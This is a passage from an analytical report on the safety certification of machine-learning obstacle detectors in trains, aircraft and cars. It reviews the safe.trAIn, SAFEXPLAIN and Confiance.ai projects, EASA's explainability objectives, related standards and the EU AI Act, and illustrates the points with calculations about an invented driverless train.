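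The models in this process describe the argument, the ODD and the workflow. Zeller and Schnitzer do not describe an MBSE system model, which would allocate functions to components. To connect the detector with accidents, the project preferred an event tree, which starts from an event and branches according to what happens next. Suppose a person steps in front of the hypothetical train once in 2,000 operating hours and gets out of the way in time in half of those cases. If the detector misses 1% of people, the collision branch has a frequency of 1/2,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 per hour, or once in 400,000 hours.

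A German draft standard relaxes the requirement on a function if other barriers reduce the risk and engineers test those barriers periodically. Röhrig explains that the project rejected this alternative because periodic tests catch parts that wear out, whereas a learned model's blind spots are there from the first day and repeating the same test will not reveal them.

### Where the argument had gaps

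Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. They consider one concern, that the meaning of "obstacle" could change over time, irrelevant because "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". The project could not demonstrate that it had mitigated the other four.

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Published methods can measure the gap, but none sufficiently shows that it has gone |
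| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to find the corner cases of the ODD, and a reliable detector of unfamiliar scenes |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Drift in the data during operation | Methods exist, but nobody had applied them to the train |

The first gap is the most damaging for this project. According to DIN, the German standards body and a project partner, the project developed its driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. If simulated people are easier to detect than real ones, for example because their outlines are sharper, a good result there is weak evidence that the system would detect people on a real line.

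Explanations had a small and rather formal part in the argument. "Lack of explainability" is concern 15, and the proposed remedy is "explainability evaluations" during training and verification of the model. Zeller and Schnitzer cite a general review of interpretability methods here but give no threshold. A separate concern about transparency calls for good documentation and a user manual that explains the basics of how the model decides. Engel and Ortmeier (2025) report in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* that one partner, the software company bridgefield, built a platform that includes explainability in a standard evaluation of models, alongside safety performance and robustness.

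This treats explainability, like robustness, as a property a detector should have. The occlusion check on the hypothetical train instead addresses one stated doubt, so an assessor can tell whether the check has resolved it.

### What TÜV Rheinland concluded

TÜV Rheinland reviewed the project's example safety case. Röhrig reports that showing that the measures were effective took a great deal of effort and that the project did not fully succeed. The argument was not yet convincing in several places, including the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, the size and representativeness of the tests, and heat maps, whose value "depends strongly on subjective interpretations" (in translation).

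In first tests, the detector did not yet perform well enough for its intended use, and it was unclear whether combining its components improved the overall result. The project considered dissimilar processing paths, a form of redundancy, but did not implement them. It also did not examine the software tools used to train and test the models, although an error in one of those tools could seriously affect the product.

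Röhrig still considers the basic method promising and says engineers would only need to apply it more thoroughly and precisely. That is fair for some of the weaknesses, since test data arrived late, the final safety case was ready only near the end of the project, and more data would help with representativeness. But more data would not make heat maps less subjective; engineers would need a numerical measure and a threshold set in advance, as in the occlusion check.

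TÜV Rheinland's review was not independent, because it was a partner in the project and led the work on requirements for the safety case. But a partner has more reason to be generous than harsh, so its criticism is more credible than its praise would have been. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* presents the train case study as a demonstration of the method's "practicality and effectiveness", but the review supports at most the claim of practicality.

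The railway standard for safety cases requires a technical report whose second section must show that the system functions correctly. The project added a "Section 2½", which could be useful well beyond this train. It covers dangerous malfunctions that tests revealed but engineers could not remove, often because changing one behaviour of a learned model has side effects elsewhere. If the hypothetical detector still missed 2% of workers on old ballast after retraining, engineers would report this here, and the assessor could decide whether other protection made up for it.

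Röhrig also expects the assessor's job to change. Assessors check a conventional system largely by comparing it with rules, but a learned component needs an argument written for the particular case and an expert to judge it, so the outcome depends heavily on who the expert is.

### SAFEXPLAIN's safety life cycle

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025. The project aimed to make deep learning software certifiable in cars, trains and satellites. The other partners were the research centres Ikerlan in Spain and RISE in Sweden, the space company AIKO, the mapping and driving software company NavInfo Europe, and the functional safety company exida.

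Conventional safety engineering follows the V-model. Engineers work down from safety goals through requirements to detailed design, then back up, testing each level against the matching description. HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems* describes AI development as directly in conflict with this process. A learned detector has no detailed design between the requirement and the finished weights, so engineers have no design description to test against at that level.

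SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that a company applies together with its existing functional safety management. It keeps the V-model and adds steps for the phases where learned components need special attention. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the European Commission's online account of the project's first 18 months, the AI-FSM life cycle covers preparing training and validation data, training the model and running it in operation. The annex format is attractive because a railway supplier would not have to replace procedures that certifiers already accept.

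Explanation methods enter this life cycle from the start, an approach that the project calls "explainability by design". For the railway case, AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) proposes using explanations both as evidence for certification and for diagnosis while the train is running. The project also developed checks that accompany each prediction and assess whether to trust it. They cover three situations:

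- The input differs from the training data. CORDIS gives the example of a dog appearing in front of a system trained only to identify people.
- The input resembles the training data, but the model still can't make a trustworthy prediction.
- The input contains too little information, for example because two objects overlap.

These checks provide a different kind of explanation from a heat map. They flag doubtful predictions to the rest of the system but don't show which part of the image the model relied on. They are probably the better choice for a runtime monitor, since ensembles outperformed ThirdEye's heat maps in the simulator experiments. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists a paper from the project that uses ensembles to make such systems more robust.

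The checks are less promising for finding shortcuts. Suppose the training images for the invented train's detector include plenty of old ballast but hardly any workers on it. A check for unfamiliar images may then accept an image of a worker on old ballast, because the worker and the ballast are each familiar. The detector could also be confidently wrong. An occlusion map is more likely to show that the detector is relying on the ballast.

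### Safety patterns and the three cases

A safety pattern is a reusable way to combine learned models with monitors or conventional software. SAFEXPLAIN defined patterns for different degrees of reliance on the learned model. The three roles below come from CORDIS, but the train examples are invented.

| Role of the learned model | Example on the train |
|---|---|
| Supplies additional safety information | It marks people on the supervisor's screen but cannot brake |
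| Intervenes in managing safety | It can ask for the brakes, and other components check or overrule it |
| Performs the safety function | It alone decides whether there is a person to brake for |

In the project's main public demonstrator, AI influences decisions but does not make them alone, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). The demonstrator consists of replaceable blocks for inference (running the learned model), supervision and diagnostics, so partners can adapt the same design to different machines. This is a sensible starting point, but it does not cover the hardest case, in which the learned model performs the safety function alone.

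In the space case, a spacecraft approaches a satellite to dock with it. A learned model estimates the satellite's position and orientation from greyscale camera images, and the navigation system uses the estimate to steer. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes an architecture with redundancy, diagnostics and supervision that runs on a commercial edge computer. At the project's closing event, the team simulated an approach and introduced sensor noise, delayed images and changes to the model. The diagnostics detected all of these anomalies, and a safety control module kept assessing whether docking was still feasible.

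The demonstration does not support AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality". The team chose the anomalies, and AIKO's account omits the number of trials and the false-alarm rate. If there was one trial of each kind of anomaly, a system that detects only 37% of such anomalies would still catch all three about one time in 20. The account also gives no comparison with a system that lacks the explanation tools, and a simple timer can detect at least one of the anomalies, a delayed picture.

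The road case concerns identifying pedestrians and avoiding them, with assisted braking as the intended use. In the rail case, learned models detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the train doors and estimate their positions, and conventional safety software shares the safety function with them. This is close to the invented train, with doors added. (insideHPC gives a different purpose for the rail version of the demonstrator, which is to spot anomalies in signalling or on-board diagnostics.)

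In the first 18 months, the partners moved all three cases onto the project's computing platform and met nearly all the requirements they had set for that stage. These milestones measure the project's progress, but a detector can meet them and still miss as many people as before. A more lasting product may be exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which is open for others to use. Triggering conditions are circumstances, such as low sun shining into a camera, that can make a system behave dangerously even when nothing has broken. A railway team could draw explanation cases from such a catalogue instead of relying on its own imagination, which would make the ODD less likely to omit something important.

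The project planned a review by exida's own experts, followed by an independent assessment by paid external certification experts, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the safety life cycle positively, but names neither the assessors nor their criteria. The statement dates from mid-project, before the case studies were finished, so it covers the process as documented. An assessor can approve a procedure for choosing training data without judging whether a particular detector recognizes pedestrians.

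### Confiance.ai's model of the engineering process

Confiance.ai made the most explicit use of MBSE. Awadid and colleagues used the MBSE method Arcadia and its software, Capella. Arcadia describes a system from four perspectives, moving from what its users need to the physical parts that provide it. Engineers normally apply it to a product such as a train or an aircraft, but Awadid and colleagues applied it to the "Trustworthiness Environment", a set of software tools for people who build systems with learned components.

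| Arcadia perspective | If the system were the invented train | In Confiance.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | What passengers and the supervisor need to do | Engineering activities that the workbench has to support |
| System analysis | Functions such as stopping for an obstacle | Services that the workbench provides to engineers |
| Logical architecture | A detector, a brake controller | Abstract resources of the workbench |
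| Physical architecture | Particular cameras, computers and brakes | Particular software tools |

The model therefore does not represent a vehicle or aircraft or its hazards, unlike the German Aerospace Center's SysML model of collision avoidance. It is meant to fill a gap in the guidance for engineers. Conventional systems and software engineering have long-established standards, but Awadid and colleagues found no detailed step-by-step guide to developing a critical system that uses machine learning. They attribute this partly to the weak connection between two professions with different cultures, and partly to how quickly the technology changes.

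They took the main steps of the process model from draft standards and the details from documents and interviews with the programme's researchers. Capella could not express all the relationships they wanted between roles, activities and exchanged items, so the programme had a plug-in developed for it.

The worked example is robustness evaluation. An engineer opens the step "evaluate the trained ML model" in the overall cycle, then the robustness activity, and then a diagram of its tasks, which correspond to particular methods and tools. Confiance.ai recommends testing first. Engineers run the model on deliberately disturbed data and measure how far it departs from its normal behaviour. They attempt a mathematical proof only if those tests go well, because proofs are resource-intensive. The same order makes sense for formal explanations, which are resource-intensive for the same reason.

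Awadid and colleagues list explainability among the properties that the process should cover, but the example doesn't include it. An explanation method would presumably appear as another activity under model evaluation, with inputs, outputs and a responsible role. That would help a team remember to do it at the right time. It would not show which hazard returns if the explanation looks wrong, because the model links activities and tools. A company would need a second model, of its own product, to show that.

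When Awadid and colleagues described the approach in 2024, work had concentrated on the first of the four perspectives and did not yet cover every engineering step. Researchers had tried each method separately on a use case but had not evaluated sequences of methods on the same one, although such sequences are the reason for having an end-to-end process. The example shows that Capella can represent a complicated engineering process at several levels of detail, but it does not test whether engineers who follow the process build better detectors.

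### Digital twins that explain themselves

A digital twin is software that represents a physical machine while it operates, receives data from it and sends commands back. Engineers can build one partly from the models they used to design the machine, including SysML models, so after certification a system model can also help explain the machine's behavior to the people running it. *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins* (Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann, 2024) sets out an architecture for this.

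The architecture uses a loop called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain). The software monitors the machine and determines whether anyone needs an explanation, which can depend, for example, on how rare the situation is or how much experience the user has with similar ones. If an explanation is needed, the software finds the machine's current state in an explanation model prepared in advance and traces the events that led to it. It then translates this trace for the recipient.

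On the invented train, with low sun shining into camera 2, the loop might run as follows:

| Phase | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Records the speed, the brake commands and the confidence of each camera |
| Analyse | Notes that the train is slowing although no signal requires it, which this supervisor has rarely seen |
| Build | Traces the slowing back to the shorter detection range, and the shorter range to camera 2 |
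| Explain | Tells the supervisor "Slowing to 65 km/h because camera 2 is unreliable", and sends the maintenance engineer the confidence readings |

Most of the work goes into preparing the explanation model. Michael and colleagues start with a formal description of the system and link each action to the condition that causes it. In their example, a car brakes when a variable h exceeds 70. That explanation is correct but useless to a passenger, so the engineers add what the variable means and remove details that each recipient doesn't need. The passenger then learns that the car stopped because its battery was overheating. A software engineer might want to know that an internal variable overflowed, which a passenger would never notice.

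A digital twin has several kinds of model, so Michael and colleagues derive one explanation tree each from formal descriptions of the system, models of its processes, and the twin's decision rules. Because the trees will overlap, the software detects duplicate branches and keeps only one of each when it merges the trees. For example, the system description and a process model may both include the requirement that the car stop when its battery overheats.

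The decision rules have the form "if this pattern occurs, take these actions and expect this result". For example, if fuel is low for the planned trip, the twin limits the car's speed, and the expected result is a longer range. When no rule fits, the twin adapts the most similar one and stores the adapted rule if it works. This adaptation is useful in a factory but a problem for a vital function, because the machine could behave differently after the certifier has examined it. The explanation model can also change during operation, so someone would have to check both the rules and the explanation model.

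The more important limit is with learned models, because the approach relies on models with distinct states and steps. Michael and colleagues say that deriving explanations from AI models is still a subject of research. On the train, the twin can explain everything that follows from low confidence in camera 2, but not why the confidence is low. An attribution method might supply part of the reason, but the supervisor's message would then be only as faithful as that method.

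Michael and colleagues illustrate the architecture with short examples about cars and report no experiment. They expect explanations to increase trust and make human-machine cooperation safer, for instance when a driver has to take over. More trust improves safety only if it leads to appropriate reliance.

### How the projects compare

| Project | What it modelled | What it explained | Intended users of the explanation | Reported outcome |
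|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe.trAIn | Safety argument, ODD and development process for a driverless train | How the obstacle detector works, partly through heat maps | Developers and assessors | A partner's review found the safety case not yet convincing |
| SAFEXPLAIN | Safety life cycle and architecture patterns | Whether to trust a prediction, among other things | Monitoring software, developers and certifiers | Unnamed assessors approved the life cycle; the space demonstration detected the injected anomalies |
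| Confiance.ai | Engineering activities and a tool workbench | Nothing in the worked example | Engineers | Evaluation of the combined process still to come |
| Digital twins | System behaviour, processes and decision rules | Why the machine took an action | Passengers, operators, engineers, lawyers or other machines | Examples only |

None of these accounts reports a certificate for a vital function or a measured improvement in safety. None describes engineers using a system model to trace an explanation of a learned model to a hazard, which would fully combine the two approaches. safe.trAIn came closest on certification, because it linked explanations to a safety argument and had an assessor look at the result. The digital twin research makes the most direct use of system models for explanation, but it does not include the learned model.

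The projects show that engineers can list concerns about a learned model and assign evidence to them, fit monitors around it on an embedded computer, or describe its development in an MBSE tool. But safe.trAIn's first tests suggest that a team can follow a well-organised workflow and still produce an unsafe detector. To find out whether a workflow improves safety, researchers would have to compare the results of teams that worked with and without it.

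Such a comparison need not be enormous. Suppose the ordinary process yields a detector that misses 1% of people, and a process with explanation checks yields one that misses 0.5%. The number of test pictures needed for each detector is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One pair of detectors would not be enough, because one team may simply be better than the other, so the experiment would need several teams for each process.

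The teams without explanation checks should get the same number of hours to spend on something else, such as collecting more pictures. HUDD's gains came mostly from additional pictures, so a comparison that ignored this extra work could credit its results to the explanations.

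## What regulators, standards and certifiers accept as evidence

Whether a learned model enters service depends on what an authority will accept as evidence. In civil aviation, EASA has published detailed guidance on explanations, with separate objectives for people who build or investigate a learned model and people who use it. Most of this guidance is still advisory or proposed, and certification experts disagree about how much weight explanations deserve.

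Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, the usual evidence is a chain of links that engineers trace from every requirement to the source code and back. A neural network such as the train's detector breaks this chain. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". This wording can mislead, because a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same picture every time. The evidence that it meets its requirement is statistical, because it is an error rate measured over many pictures.

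### EASA's limits on learned models

EASA's main guidance is its concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 2 appeared in March 2024. It replaces the missing part of the chain with "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. It also sorts applications by how much authority the system has:

- **Level 1:** the system assists a person, who decides and acts.
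- **Level 2:** the system can also choose and carry out actions, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time.
- **Level 3:** the system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or is absent.

Issue 2 gives objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. The hypothetical train would be Level 3, because it brakes by itself while one supervisor oversees several trains. EASA's example of this arrangement is a person on the ground managing several drones.

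A second limit is how critical the function is. For models trained on labelled examples, such as the train's detector, EASA will initially not accept a learned component that has to meet level A or B, the two strictest levels of development rigour. The agency says it has little operating experience and that there are not yet ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. So a supplier can't currently get a learned component approved at these levels, even with good explanations.

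Designers may not be able to use architecture to get around this. Fenn and colleagues described a design in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complex function meets only level C. But EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component, which seems to prevent designers from using the monitor to justify level C for a learned model.

### Explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators

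EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It groups developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators because they all want detailed information about how the model works internally. Nine objectives apply to this group.

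| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example on the train |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and 02 | List who needs explanations, other than end users, and why | The certifier needs to know whether the detector relies on the background |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | Occlusion with grey patches |
| EXP-04 | Provide a confidence level for the output | The detector reports how uncertain it is |
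| EXP-05 to 07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits | The train recognises fog that is outside the ODD |
| EXP-08 and 09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | The train stores pictures, scores and brake commands |

Only EXP-03 concerns the choice of explanation methods. Six of the nine objectives cover confidence, monitoring and recording, which are useful for safety even if no heat maps are produced.

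EASA expects the explanations to do at least three things: strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias that remains in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Current methods cannot adequately support that claim, as the experiments on unsuspected spurious cues showed.

The concept paper lists possible methods for image networks, including saliency maps and images generated to activate particular parts of the network. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research. EXP-03 sets no threshold for faithfulness, so an applicant could name a method whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. An assessor would have to ask for a randomisation check separately.

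EASA puts learning assurance before explainability, which it considers "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. It does not intend explanations to replace testing. The agency also accepts that engineers may not always be able to understand a model's inner workings, so it has a separate set of objectives for mitigating the remaining risk.

EASA sets out which objectives to revisit after each of four kinds of change. The objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply again after all four, and the one on choosing explanation methods applies again after three. Engineers could build these rules into a system model so that it flags the affected evidence when someone replaces a camera or retrains the detector.

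Three groups use the data that the recording objective calls for. The operating organisation monitors whether people use the system safely, the manufacturer looks for drift away from the original ODD, and investigators reconstruct accidents. For investigators, the record should contain the sequence of inputs and outputs, and on an aircraft it should be stored in memory that survives a crash. If a train stored only the detector's outputs, investigators would know that the detector had missed a person but could not use occlusion, which covers parts of the original picture, to find out why. They would also need the exact version of the detector that was running.

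### Explanations for operators

Ten further objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concern pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users. The applicant has to decide which outputs need an explanation, then present each explanation clearly and make it relevant. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. This standard is close to the definition of appropriate reliance and stricter than making people feel informed.

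Other objectives cover detail and timing. EASA warns that a long explanation loses its value if the user has no time to absorb it, and that in some time-critical situations an explanation helps only afterwards. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and their training should cover how the system works so that they can interpret its behaviour without waiting for a message. The second-to-last objective requires procedures for handling warnings about the ODD or low confidence, and the last requires timely information about unsafe operating conditions. The message "Camera 2 unreliable. Braking distance not assured above 65 km/h" would suit the last objective.

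EASA suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with little trust may want more. This suggestion is questionable because users who trust a system too much are the most likely to follow its wrong advice. Giving them less information could make overreliance worse, although more information might not help either.

Objective EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. It is the operator objective that comes closest to requiring faithfulness. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not the one on validity.

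The need for explanations also varies with the system's authority. At Level 1A, where the system barely changes the user's work, existing rules for interface design are enough. Explanations become necessary from Level 1B, where the system recommends a decision. At Level 3B there is no user, so EASA requires no explanations during operation. The case for such a system would have to rest on evidence available to developers and certifiers.

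### What is advisory and what is proposed

| Document | Date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Advisory |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed rules |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; consultation closed on 12 August |
| ED-324, an industry standard | Target of December 2026 | In development |

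Advisory guidance can still affect a supplier, because EASA may refer to Issue 2 in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how requirements apply to one project. But EASA states that following the guidance does not guarantee approval.

NPA 2025-07 would turn part of this advice into regulation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 2, so the new rules start from Issue 2's explainability objectives. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment.

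These specifications are generic. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second NPA will connect them to existing aviation regulations. This matters to manufacturers because those regulations determine what a particular aircraft or air traffic system needs for approval. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

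Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3 (EASA, 2026). It also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Level 3 extension is the most relevant to driverless trains because the person in charge may be remote or absent.

EASA has also moved some topics between categories, including overreliance, which went from the ethics objectives to human factors (Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). It fits better there because human factors specialists can test for overreliance with real users, whereas an ethics assessment might only discuss it.

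The September paper includes questions that authorities can put to applicants, such as how the evidence links to the safety assessment. An applicant could answer that question with the trace links in a system model, although well-kept documents might also be enough. The paper also covers the qualification of AI-based tools, which could affect explanation methods. EASA proposes that an organisation need not qualify such a tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should qualify it in proportion to the risk if people rely on the output in safety work without that verification.

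If assessors applied the same principle to explanation software, developers could freely use the software to look for faults that they then confirm with photographs. But a supplier who cites heat maps that show no faults in the assurance case would first have to show that the software produces correct maps.

### Other standards and the AI Act

ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards caused by triggering conditions rather than broken parts. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), the standard recommends analysing a learned model's interpretability to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. A developer can set a pass/fail criterion for this analysis, similar to the 60% threshold in the train's occlusion check.

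Two newer documents deal with AI more directly. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and AI in road vehicles, calls on developers to derive a learned component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and to provide an assurance argument. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI systems, covers other industries as well. It distinguishes technologies that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no sufficient methods are known. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a product to meet.

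British nuclear regulation sets goals more than it prescribes methods. A site's operator must have an adequate safety case. For software in safety systems, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects evidence of good development practice and independent checks of the finished product. An explanation check by a team independent of the supplier might contribute to those checks. In 2024, ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications, which are guidance, not law.

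Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Both articles mostly concern the operator's decisions, and neither sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

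The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system (Council of the European Union). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Even then, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to trains, aircraft or cars. These products remain under their own safety legislation, and the Act obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. This is why EASA is preparing its own specifications. The requirements would apply to the invented train only through railway law.

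| Document | Legal force | Role of explanations | Link to system safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Show that decisions rest on relevant data | Starts from hazards and the conditions that trigger them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | One property among several that may support safety | Derives the component's requirements from the vehicle's |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | One property to consider | Considers how the safety function uses the AI |
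| ONR's approach | Safety case mandatory, AI guidance advisory | Possible support for a claim | Evidence belongs to the site's safety case |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding, but postponed and indirect for transport | Help people interpret and oversee the system | Through the risk management that Article 9 requires |

### An argument pattern for interpretability

A supplier who decides to use explanations still has to argue that they are good enough. Ward and Habli's pattern is a reusable structure for that argument. Its main claim is that the learned model is interpretable enough for its intended use. The supplier then has to show that it uses the right interpretability method and presents the results in the right format for the context, meaning the time, setting and audience.

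"The detector is explainable" is too vague to be a claim. Filling in the pattern for two of the train's audiences, with invented entries, shows why.

| Part of the argument | Certifier | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Before approval and after each retraining | While the train is standing still |
| Setting | An office, with access to the model and test data | A control room, with several trains to oversee |
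| Claim about the method | Occlusion reveals a detector that relies on the background | The message names the true cause of the restriction |
| Evidence for it | The check fails detectors deliberately trained on a shortcut | Staged camera faults produce the correct message |
| Claim about the format | The shares and failed cases are clear enough to judge | Supervisors understand the message within seconds |
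| Evidence for it | Several assessors reach the same verdict separately | Timed trials with supervisors |

Claims about an explanation's format need evidence from people. A supplier might overlook this because a computer can test the claims about the method. TÜV Rheinland complained that the value of safe.trAIn's heat maps depended on subjective interpretation, which would count against a claim about their format. If assessors draw different conclusions from the same map, the format is wrong for them, even if the map is faithful.

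The pattern covers only interpretability, so its main claim has to support another claim in the wider assurance case, such as that the miss rate measured in tests holds throughout the ODD.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a British case study from Assurance Platform, also makes explainability the goal of an assurance argument. It covers a learned agent from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air navigation company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project trains and evaluates its agents in a digital twin of London's en route airspace, which incorporates data from over 20 million flights. Researchers can replay and alter traffic in the twin to compare an agent's explanations with its behaviour. A railway supplier would need a comparably detailed simulator to do the same.

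### What certification experts think

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from January to March 2024 about using explanation methods in certification. All were from, or lived permanently in, Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and required them to know about both AI certification and explanation methods, a combination few people have. They dropped two further interviews because the participants lacked expertise in one of the two fields.

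Most of the reported successes came during development, when the experts used explanations to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data better. Projects failed when the intended audience could not understand the explanations, when experts had no time to look at them, or when nobody knew enough to verify a suspicious correlation. Many practitioners chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, although they knew it had been criticised and doubted its reliability.

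The experts split into two groups on certification. One expected explanations to have little influence, because authorities can set performance thresholds instead and explanation methods are not robust or complete enough for complex applications. This group also thought that an explanation that fully captured a complex model would be too intricate to help. Almost all the interviewees, across both groups, thought that explainability could not be truly measured, or that measuring it would at least require user studies.

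The other camp included many who had used explanations successfully. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a method that finds them, even without a numerical measure of the method's quality. But they considered it only one small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification and the judgement of human inspectors.

The camps disagree less than they appear to, and a calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose 200 of 1,000 detectors rely on a dangerous shortcut, and an explanation check rejects 40% of them and 10% of the 800 sound ones.

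| | Dangerous shortcut | Sound | Share with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the check | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Passes the check | 120 | 720 | 14% |

A pass lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 14%, which is hardly enough to affect an approval. A failure raises it to 50%, which justifies further tests. Experts who think of certification as confirming that a product is safe will see little value in the check, while those who think of it as catching unsafe products will see more.

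Two interviewees raised a problem for both camps. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence itself is correct. That assumption is unsafe for explanations, because a manufacturer can submit a wrong one by mistake or manipulate one deliberately. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for correctness. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee it with current methods, and certifiers would need considerable expertise to examine how the evidence was produced. Certifiers could partly solve this by rerunning a sample of the explanations themselves, which would catch mistakes in the supplier's software but not a method that is unfaithful by design.

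Some of the experts also doubted whether standards bodies could settle the matter. One said that committee members have other duties and may lack time to keep up with such a fast-changing field. Two argued that explainability is more a question for society than for engineers. That may be true of a loan application, where the applicant has an interest in the reasons, but it is less convincing for a train, because whether a detector relies on ballast is a technical question.

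The interviews show the opinions of a small group of specialists and can't settle whether explanations improve certification. Fresz and colleagues expect that interviewing more experts like these would add nothing, since opinions had converged on using explanations as an incomplete debugging tool or not at all. But the interviewees came from one region and one professional network, and may agree because they share the same background. The selection criteria also excluded people who had never worked with explanation methods, and a railway assessor without that experience might see the question differently.

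The European and international pilots' associations have since included transparent and explainable systems among their priorities for regulation (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). They also insist that AI must support pilots, not replace them. Their joint paper sets out the wishes of people whose jobs are at stake, and it is not evidence that explanations make flying safer.

### Faults that test scores hide

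The main argument for requiring explanations is that a model can score well on tests for the wrong reasons. Vinuesa and colleagues compare explaining a model to inspecting a structure, because explanations can reveal why the model works and not only how well it did on past tests. They suggest judging explanations against known physics, such as conservation laws. This suits models of airflow or structural loads, where engineers know what a correct relationship looks like. It is harder to apply to a model that detects people, because no law of physics defines a person.

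Vinuesa and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument: a perfect model would never fail and so would need no explanation. This has little practical force because a certifier cannot know that a model is perfect. A better objection is that the tests were at fault, not the lack of explanations. In the ballast example, testing with 300 pictures of workers on old ballast would have exposed about 33 misses without a heat map.

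But someone has to think of ballast before testing for it. The engineers had listed light, weather, distance and background as conditions, but had not divided background by the age of the stone. The heat map showed them that they could add this condition to the test plan. Explanations are therefore valuable for deciding what to test, at least when the cue is visible in one part of the picture, but that doesn't make a clean heat map valuable as evidence.

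### Testing and monitoring without explanations

Experts who expect little from explanations can point to other industries and products where authorities rely on measured performance. The safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, contained no explanations of its learned models. An explanation may add little if tests cover the whole ODD and monitors check for unfamiliar conditions.

The difficulty is in covering the whole ODD. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells to check the data and the model's stability in each. The number of cells grows very quickly. Suppose the train's ODD has eight conditions, such as light and distance, with five ranges each. That makes

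5⁸ = 390,625 cells.

It takes about 300 pictures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one cell of the operational design domain (ODD) is below 1%. Doing this for the whole ODD takes roughly 117 million pictures.

Testers can reduce the number of pictures needed by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 cells. Because each picture counts towards all 28 pairs, a balanced set of 7,500 pictures puts 300 in every cell of every pair. A set this size is practical, but it could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a distant worker on old ballast in low sun.

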